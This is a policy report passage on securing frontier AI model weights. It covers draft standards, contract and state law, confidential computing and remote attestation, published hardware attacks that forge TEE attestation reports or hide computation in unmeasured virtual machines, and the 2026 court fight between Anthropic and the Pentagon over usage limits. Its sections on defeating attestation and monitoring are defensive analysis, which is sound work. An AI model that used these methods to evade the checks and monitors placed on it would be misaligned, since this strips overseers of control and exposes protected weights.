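Several of these authors want more spending on security, and Thiergart helps run the project that wrote the SL5 draft. Still, they had better access to the companies than most outsiders, and there is little public information to check their claims against. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, having judged that the attacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government.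 As long as companies can decide for themselves whether to report breaches, outsiders cannot know how many occur.

### How a draft becomes binding

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the government can require it of companies that do business with federal agencies, as it did with SP 800-53 through FedRAMP. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the finished SP 800-239 could enter federal contracts in the same way.

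Another RAND report describes stronger and weaker ways to apply security standards. A government could enforce them on every developer of high-risk models, or require authorization only for developers that sell to the federal government. Companies could instead form a consortium that certifies its members, or regulate themselves with government help. Only the first option would bind a developer that stayed out of the consortium and sold nothing to the government.

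Congress has chosen to set security requirements for military AI through contracts. Section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI systems that the Pentagon acquires. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host those systems will have to follow it. The strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down.

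The law covers a system's weights, so if the Pentagon bought a model that the developer also sold to the public, the framework might apply to the developer's commercial copies, which FedRAMP does not cover. But the law also calls for narrowly tailored requirements, so the Pentagon could decide to protect only its own copy.

The framework has no deadline. The Pentagon had to send Congress a status report by June 16, 2026, and does not appear to have published a framework since. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began in the 2020 defense act and wasn't finished until the autumn of 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031, well after the SL5 target.

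Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the duty concerning model weights starts in January 2028. From then, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfer. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage mentions threats from both inside and outside the company.

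"Unreleased" could mean that the developer has not published the weights, or that it has not yet put the model on the market. Under the second reading, the virology model would lose this protection on the day customers could first use it.

The act requires no particular security level or certified facility. A company could promise modest measures for a model that foreign spies badly want, and the auditor would check mainly whether it had kept the promise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the mandatory independent audit among the main differences from similar laws in California and New York. The developer hires the auditor, which is the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

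National and industry standards could still influence these promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers must document how they incorporate recognized best practices. Once NIST finishes its guidance, a company that ignored it would probably have to explain why. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

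The act also treats unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state within 72 hours. These reports may eventually provide better evidence about security than the 2025 estimates.

### The cost of strict standards

A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the resulting harm. If thieves used the virology model to make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on the victims. IAPS argues that companies therefore spend too little on security, and that governments should act soon because many protections are far cheaper to add during construction than afterwards. A data center finished in 2026 without shielding may never qualify for SL5 at a reasonable price. IAPS also notes that weights are unusually easy to protect for secrets, since nobody can memorize a terabyte of data or pass it on in conversation.

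Strict rules would change how AI companies work, though. Many of their engineers are not US citizens, and Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for the industry. She also expects that dividing research into sealed compartments, as secret government programs do, would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers want to move to a remote site to be near the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some protective measures may need government support and years of preparation.

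Any delay would also hold up the model's useful work, including vaccine research. Even the strictest standard does not guarantee security, and IAPS acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems.

Assessors would probably be scarce. Someone certifying an SL5 site would need to understand radio shielding, chip design, background checks and AI software, and few people outside government have much experience with all of these. FedRAMP's small staff struggled to understand a very large but otherwise ordinary cloud service.

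The expense would also favor the biggest hosts. If only three companies could afford qualifying data centers, smaller developers would have to rent from them, sometimes from a direct competitor. A flaw in one host's design could expose several developers' models at once. On the other hand, a regulator could inspect three hosts much more thoroughly than thirty, though refusing a certificate to one of them would disrupt many customers, as with GCC High.

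IAPS proposes phasing in a standard, starting with current best practice and adding protection against state attackers later. This seems more realistic than demanding SL5 at once, because developers were probably near SL3 in 2025 and some of the necessary hardware isn't available. The first phase may already have a candidate, since the agenda for a workshop at NIST (2026) listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 alongside one on the SL5 draft.

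Governments could also pay for part of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, so that companies could adopt SL5 if it became necessary. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach higher security levels.

### Misuse by authorized customers

All these drafts are mainly about theft and tampering. The foundation's analysis leaves out data centers that serve customers, and the SL5 network has no outside customers to supervise. The SL5 draft requires companies to screen prompts for attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, but the aim is to prevent sabotage of research and exposure of secrets. An employee with proper access who asked for help with a weapon would not necessarily break any of the 43 controls.

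NIST's draft comes closest to addressing how customers use a model. In it, Guo and Tomlinson describe a gateway that receives every request, filters content and limits how often each customer can use the model. They recommend recording prompts and answers, and having another AI system examine prompts before they reach the model. These tools could enforce restrictions on use, but the draft presents them largely as protection for the model and its data. A main purpose is to catch competitors who try to distill the model by sending huge numbers of automated queries.

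The impostor with the invented biotech firm might ask only a dozen questions, all ordinary in vaccine research. The gateway would record them, but nothing in them would trigger software that detects mass copying. The draft also does not require anyone to check whether her firm exists.

The Illinois act also requires the developer to say which dangerous capabilities it looks for and how it reduces the risk, including the risk that its model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. That duty could lead a company to check its customers' identities. But it applies wherever the model runs, and a data center's security certificate would not show whether the developer had met it.

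## Confidential computing: releasing a model only to verified hardware

An inspector might visit a certified data center once a year. Between visits, the regulator has to trust the operator to keep running the approved software on the approved machines. Confidential computing adds a check each time a model starts. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine that can prove what hardware it has and what software it is running.

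Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated and encrypted parts of a processor. Normally, an administrator can read a file in memory once the processor has decrypted it. With a TEE, the data in main memory stay encrypted and the processor blocks other software from reading them. Current TEEs can protect a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), so developers can run most existing programs unchanged. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

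### One deployment from delivery to first answer

Suppose a vaccine institute wants to run the virology model in its own data center to avoid sending unpublished research to another company. The developer is willing but doesn't want the institute's administrators to copy the weights. Nvidia has published a design for this situation, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI use Nvidia's technology to protect model weights on customers' premises.

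The developer first encrypts the weights and sends the file to the institute. Anyone there can copy the file, but nobody can run the model without the key.

When the server starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. The server combines each new hash with a running value:

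new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they started. If the institute added a program that copied memory to a disk, the value would change.

The institute could still lie about the result, so the chip signs the measurements, producing an attestation report. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders verify the chip's signature. The key and the fixed hardware around it are the root of trust, which everyone has to trust because no deeper layer can check it.

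A dishonest operator might save a good report and send it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it uses only once, and the chip includes the nonce in the report it signs.

The model runs mostly on AI chips (GPUs), which need their own reports. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that each GPU has its own built-in key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A GPU's report isn't enough by itself because, as Intel explains, the GPU's security depends on the TEE in the server's main processor (CPU), which manages the data going in and out. If the CPU were unprotected, an administrator could read all the data before it reached the GPU. The verifier therefore checks both reports together, a procedure called composite attestation.

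Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the remaining steps. Software in the protected virtual machine sends the reports to a key broker, which forwards them to an attestation service. That service compares the measurements with a list of approved values and can have Nvidia or Intel check the evidence from their own chips. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key into the protected memory, where the server decrypts the weights and loads the model.

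Up to eight GPUs can work together in one protected virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is always encrypted, but traffic among the GPUs is encrypted only on Blackwell chips, not on the older Hopper chips. A Hopper H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could not hold the one-terabyte model from the six-month test.

Encryption slows down data moving into and out of a GPU. A model's weights are sent to the GPU once, when the model loads, and questions and answers are small, so a chat service should lose less speed than a program that constantly moves large files. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell chips can also avoid an extra copying step if the CPU supports it.

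### What a regulator could add

In the arrangement described so far, the developer makes all the decisions, since it chooses the approved values and its broker holds the key. A regulator could add a condition that the chip must be on a list of those in certified facilities. Each chip has a unique ID, which the broker could look up on the list before releasing the key.

The regulator could also make approvals expire, for example after 90 days. But a server that already has the key might run for months without restarting, so the approved software would have to request a renewal and shut itself down if none arrived. If the institute removed that feature, the software's measurement would change and the broker would refuse the next key.

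Nvidia's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes a "key-release authority" that shares responsibility for the broker, its policies and its audit records. A government agency could take this role, but if it held the keys to every regulated model, a break-in could expose all of them, and an outage could stop a hospital's system from restarting. It would probably be safer for developers to keep the keys while the regulator signed the list of sites and received a record of every release, showing where and when each protected copy started.

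Approving software updates would take a lot of work. A new driver or a small fix to the serving program changes the measurements, so someone has to approve the new values. An agency the size of FedRAMP, with two dozen employees, could not study every update from every developer. It might accept a notice for minor changes, as FedRAMP does, or let accredited laboratories approve them.

Key release also controls only the copies that a developer distributes in encrypted form. A thief who takes an unencrypted copy from the training cluster doesn't have to contact the broker, and neither does someone who downloads an open-weight model. The developer has the unencrypted weights, so encryption can't stop it from running them anywhere, though the law could forbid it.

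### Cohere's encrypted vault

The AI company Cohere already uses composite attestation in a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted. The service protects customers' data from the company that runs the model, which is the reverse of the institute's case. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer installs a small program that checks the remote machine before sending it any data.

On machines with AMD CPUs, the customer's program sends a nonce and checks the CPU's report itself, using Nvidia's verification service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the attestation evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for only a few minutes. In both cases, the evidence includes the public key that the customer uses to encrypt requests. Only the machine that passed the check can decrypt them, so nobody can pass the check with one machine and then read the requests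 on another.

A matching fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows what the approved software does, so Cohere publishes the code in a form that outsiders can rebuild. If their build has the approved measurements, they know the vault runs the published code. They still have to read that code, because software inside a TEE can access the customer's data. Apple has taken a similar approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices.

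The most useful feature for a regulator may be the attestation certificate that comes with every answer. An inspector with an ordinary account could use it to check every day, from her office, which software had produced an answer.

However, the encryption also prevents Cohere from reading requests to look for misuse. The developer of the virology model would have the same problem at the vaccine institute. In Nvidia's design, the developer sees neither questions nor answers, and the customer decides what the system logs. Screening for misuse would have to run inside the TEE as part of the approved software. A regulator that wanted records of suspicious requests would have to require them, since the customer might prefer to keep none.

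### What an attestation report proves

An attestation report is evidence about a chip and the software it measured. Anything else depends on what the designers chose to include.

| Question | Does an ordinary report answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, unless someone has extracted a signing key | Excluding chips with known flaws |
| Which software started? | Yes, for the parts the system measured | Published code that others can rebuild |
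| Which weights is it running? | Only if the software also measures the weights | A hash of the weights in the report |
| Where is the machine? | No | A list of chip IDs that inspectors have checked |
| Who is asking, and why? | No | Account checks and human judgment |

The third row is easy to overlook. Cohere says its measurements cover the firmware, the core of the operating system, the inference software, the rules for running it, and the GPU's firmware and driver. It doesn't list the weights separately. In the institute's deployment, the key gives some indirect evidence of which model is loaded, because it decrypts only the virology model. But the broker would not know whether the software also loaded a second model.

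Even the software measurements can be incomplete, because a program's behavior can depend on settings they leave out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem. For example, if the report covered a content filter but not the setting that turned it on, the institute could turn the filter off and still pass. A report made at startup also can't show whether an intruder changed the software later.

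Attestation doesn't help much against the impostor with the invented biotech firm either. The approved software could refuse requests from anyone without a signed credential, and the attestation report would show that this check was in place. But whoever issued the credential would still have to discover that the firm doesn't exist.

### Attaching test results to a particular model

FedRAMP and the French health data certificate don't track which model a service runs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that would reveal a change of model. The developer sends its encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends its encrypted test questions and testing software. Neither can read the other's files, so the developer can't train the model on the questions and the auditor can't copy the model.

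The TEE runs the test and records the score in a public log, along with hashes of the weights, the test questions and the testing software. When the developer later offers the model to the public, it loads the weights into another TEE, which calculates their hash and stops if it differs from the audited one. Each user receives a signed statement linking their question, the answer, the model and its test score.

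A regulator could use confidential computing to enforce the "model deployment card" from *Certified Safe*. The card would list the hash of the approved weights, and an approved host could not quietly substitute another model. Any further training changes the hash, so the rule would have to specify which modified versions need a new test.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on a small model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, which they compressed to fit. They ran it on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and asked it 500 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarizing and toxic conversations. The compressed model got 51.4% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU.

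| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of CPU cores, no TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

They summarize the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure is right, but the second compares the GPU with the CPU *without* a TEE. The prices in the table give a much larger difference for the TEE version:

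$5.80 ÷ $0.12 ≈ 48.

Most of this overhead comes from using a CPU rather than a GPU. On the same number of cores, the TEE made the model only about 10% slower, but it needed a larger and more expensive machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on GPUs with built-in confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

A regulator could probably afford an audit even at the prototype's prices, since each version of a model needs only one. A popular chat service couldn't run at 48 times the normal cost and two tokens a second. The log also can't correct a poor test, so if the questions miss the virology model's dangerous knowledge, the TEE will still certify a reassuring score.

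### The case for TEEs in AI governance

Gloria Z wrote the post as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, but it gives only the author's views. The use it considers, verifying an international agreement that restricts dangerous AI, is more ambitious than a hosting requirement.

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), an auditor can check that every request passes through the required filters and access checks without seeing the requests. A second private system could review the requests that the filters flag. A government could therefore prevent misuse without reading users' conversations, which many people assume is impossible.

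The other main argument is that if businesses pay to develop the hardware and the checking software for commercial reasons, regulators can reuse both. That is much easier than persuading companies to install equipment that only a government wants. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on TEEs because they think customers want such services.

Gloria Z also describes serious problems, including reliance on a few chip manufacturers for the root of trust. Anyone who controlled a manufacturer's signing keys could produce valid reports for software that was not running, even without a chip. Outsiders also can't easily inspect the chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security review, found that most parts of Nvidia's system remain closed.

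Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each reader can rely on the vendor they trust. But every additional vendor gives a thief another way to steal the weights, because one broken TEE is enough to expose them.

Another problem is that a report covers one virtual machine, not the whole computer. The operator could run approved software in one virtual machine and something forbidden in another, and neither would show up in the other's report. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that hides 1% of its capacity. Those 100 GPUs perform 10^17 operations a second, so they would need

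10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days,

to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Power meters, network monitoring and surprise tests might reveal the hidden work, but nobody has a settled method for finding all of it.

This gap matters less for a hosting requirement. The regulator wants to keep the virology model's weights inside approved machines, and an unapproved virtual machine can't get the key to decrypt them. The regulator needs to account for every other computation in the building only if it is also looking for stolen or unlicensed models.

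Gloria Z still thinks most of the security problems can be fixed and recommends chips with openly published designs, but warns that commercial systems are designed to resist a dishonest cloud operator who wants to save money, whereas a treaty has to withstand a government with physical access to the machines and influence over the manufacturers.

### Attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks that defeat TEEs if the attacker can physically reach the server. All three use a cheap device connected to the server's memory.

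Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, helped develop Battering RAM, a device that the university says cost less than €50 and needed only limited access to the server's motherboard. The team used it to extract sensitive information from protected servers. The WireTap attack used less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a signing key from an Intel processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers could then forge reports that passed Intel's verification software.

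The third attack, TEE.fail, is the most important for AI. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the earlier two worked only with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also affects the latest Intel and AMD systems. Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* (2026) reports taking signing keys from fully updated Intel machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates. The researchers then ran AI software with no TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check by using a report from a GPU in a different computer.

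A key broker that relied on such a report could send the virology model's key to a thief. Two months before the researchers announced TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against such devices among Nvidia's goals. But Nvidia's GPUs depend on CPUs from Intel and AMD, and neither company promises protection against such attacks.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives much the same answer to a report from researchers including the KU Leuven team. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the memory encryption in existing CPUs. But AMD sometimes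 helps with attacks it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit.

Several findings from 2026 are more worrying for cloud customers, because the attacker needs only control of the host's software:

- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. With it, an attacker could forge a valid report for any version of the firmware, including versions that fix the flaw. AMD acknowledged the first of the two vulnerabilities they used and published a security notice about it.
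- An attack called Fabricked lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to describe the same problem and lists fixes that AMD has released or plans to release.
- Researchers found that a malicious host could infer some of the data in Intel's protected virtual machines, an attack they called TDXRay. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance.

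A regulator would have to respond to such findings quickly. Normally it could require the latest firmware, since the chip's attestation report states the version. Shen and Qin's result rules this out for one generation of AMD chips, because a forged report can show any version. The safest response would be to stop approving that generation, even if this shut down services that people relied on. FedRAMP faced a similar difficulty with GCC High.

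### Hosts that own the machine

Intel and AMD assume that the data center keeps attackers away from the servers. That assumption is reasonable for a company that rents space from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers. But a regulator may want attestation because it does not fully trust the data center.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that a data center can serve as a neutral third party, because a provider caught attacking its own servers would damage its reputation and lose business. The argument works best for a large cloud provider with thousands of customers. Its technicians would also have to get past cameras, locked cages and colleagues to attack a server. The vaccine institute's director, by contrast, can let anyone into the server room, turn off the cameras, and buy an identical server to practice on. The institute might also value the virology model more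 than its own reputation as a host.

If a foreign government controlled the institute, confidential computing would offer little assurance. The developer could instead keep the model in its own data center and let the institute use it over the internet, though the institute would then have to send its research outside. If the institute is honest, a TEE still makes theft much harder for an outside hacker or a single dishonest administrator, who may be unable to open a server unnoticed.

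### Checking where a chip is

An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can pretend that the server is in a certified data center, because an ordinary attestation report does not include the server's location. Blockchain networks faced this problem early because some let anyone join with a TEE in any location. WireTap recommends that such networks require further permission, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular CPUs in places known to be secure.

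The idea of checking location through hardware dates back to at least 2013, when Route Fifty reported that NIST's cybersecurity center had demonstrated a way for cloud customers to use a hardware root of trust to confirm that their work was running in a secure location. *Proof of Cloud* proposes combining the chip manufacturer's root of trust with a second one from the data center's owner, for example in a separate security chip.

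A simpler method is to keep a list of chip IDs. Flashbots, which develops technology for the Ethereum blockchain, says Google publishes a registry of its confidential computing hosts. A verifier can look up the ID from an Intel report in this registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google. zkVerify (2025) describes a wider registry, run by an alliance it had joined, that links Intel and AMD chips to verified facilities. Several members check and sign each entry, so no single member can change the list.

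*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version that any organization could use. The organization issues a certificate for each chip in its buildings and can cancel it later without waiting for the manufacturer. AMD already has a key that shows which cloud provider a report came from, but it is meant for registered providers. Intel's version lets any owner vouch for a machine but works only with Intel chips. Sakurai's prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although the Arm chip was simulated. The additional check took about five milliseconds on the Intel systems he tested.

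A list of this kind stops an attacker who extracts a key from an unlisted machine, because the manufacturer's certificates connect the key to that machine's ID. It doesn't stop an attacker who targets a listed machine. Sakurai excludes that case and makes each organization responsible for its own buildings. The vaccine institute could therefore certify its own servers and then attack them, so a regulator would want its inspectors to sign the list instead.

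Response times can provide a rough check on the list. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a verifier's message within that time, it is at most about 100 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. This could show that a server had not moved to another continent, but not whether it was in the certified building or one nearby. A thief with the chip's extracted key could also pass the check by answering from a computer near the verifier.

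### Combining inspection and attestation

On-site inspections and attestation reports cover different weaknesses. An inspector can see the locks, talk to the staff and notice an unfamiliar device in a server, but can't tell which software the server will run next week. The verifier can request an attestation report at any time to identify the software, but the report doesn't show who has been in the room.

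At the vaccine institute, an inspector could watch the servers arrive, record each chip's ID and seal the racks. The regulator would add the IDs to its list, and the developer's broker would check the list before every key release. At the next visit, the inspector would look for missing servers and broken seals, and compare the institute's records with the broker's. If the broker had released a key to a chip while the chip's server was switched off, someone had probably extracted the chip's signing key.

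Someone could also extract a key from a server in a warehouse before delivery, then use it after the inspector has listed the machine. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset certain information when they install a server, which some Intel systems allow. Buying directly from the manufacturer would also reduce the risk.

Yearly visits are too rare to protect the hardware on their own, because the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes to get a signing key. The site would also need alarms that detect tampering, which the expired US export rule required, and a rule against anyone working on the servers alone, which the SL5 draft requires for its protected areas. If the host owns the site, the alarms would also need to alert someone outside the institute, because the people who normally respond to them might be the ones opening the server.

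## Claude on Pentagon networks: who decides permitted use

A regulator can inspect the machines that run the virology model, even though the vaccine institute owns them. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, controls its own networks and also approves the cloud services on them. In 2026, the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court against each other over what the military could do with Claude. The dispute had little to do with the security of the data centers, which had already passed the department's assessments.

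### How Claude reached classified networks

The department gives each cloud service an impact level, which determines what information the service may hold.

| Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled records |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
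| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Top Secret information needs a separate approval. As with FedRAMP, the approval level depends on the data, so the same IL6 approval would cover a military laboratory whether it used the virology model to design a vaccine or a pathogen.

Claude reached IL6 through another company's approval. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud division and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military. According to the announcement, republished by TechPowerUp (2024), Claude would run in Palantir's IL6 environment with Amazon's support. Both hosts already had approval ("accreditation" in the announcement) from the department's Defense Information Systems Agency. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) listed intended tasks, including finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing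 documents.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. That June, Claude received approval for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of who controlled the models. Anthropic trained each model and handed it to the department or a contractor. The cloud providers and the department then tested it, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone used it in operations. After that, Anthropic could not change the model or shut it down. An update meant replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, which had to go through the same tests.

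Anthropic also couldn't read the military's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The government offered no evidence against this account.

The only limits on use were therefore in Anthropic's usage policy. The military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

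### The negotiations

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, so it might drop its limit on that use for a better model. Its argument for limiting surveillance was instead that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, the government might lawfully obtain location records, social media posts and public documents, and a model might then combine them into a profile of everyone who attended a protest.

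The department's spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or use weapons that operated without human involvement. But the two sides disagreed about who would decide unclear cases, such as how much surveillance counts as "mass". Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers would decide, subject to Congress and the courts, while Anthropic's terms would give a private company a say.

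The government had a reasonable objection to Anthropic's usage limits. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a commander may have no time to consult a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told the department in December 2025 that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond these limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

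Distrust grew further after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

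On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

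The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Formal notice of the designation arrived later that day.

### Two designations and two rulings

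Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review its use.

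In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the company did not meet the first law's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism of the government. By then, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

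The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin doubted this fear was genuine, since agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying it.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael insisted a week after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force because the appeals court had refused in April to suspend it.

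That court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's statement that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had argued that it couldn't switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old ones forever. This is the strongest part of the government's case, because tests before deployment can only sample a model's behavior and can't reproduce every situation in a war. But that is true of every supplier's models, so the argument could justify excluding any company that insists on limits.

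Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that the law was about deceptive, subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin thought the government was retaliating for public criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

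Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons or whether any particular kind of surveillance is legal. The courts also did not have to decide whether the department must buy from a supplier that limits use, since Anthropic agreed that the department does not have to. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer argued that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. The designation goes further and prevents other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

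On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

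### Tools for enforcing the limits

Even if the department had signed a contract that included both of Anthropic's limits, Anthropic would still have needed a way to check that the military was following them or stop it from breaking them.

| Tool | What it needs from the host | If the customer controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Honest information about how people use the model | The developer may never learn of a breach |
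| Training the model to refuse | Unmodified weights | The customer can reject that version, or retrain it if it has the weights |
| Account controls | Limits on which people and software can reach the model | The customer can give anyone access |
| Logs | Complete records that a reviewer can read | The customer decides what to record and who sees it |
| Outside inspection | Access to the site, staff and records | The customer can refuse, unless the law requires access |

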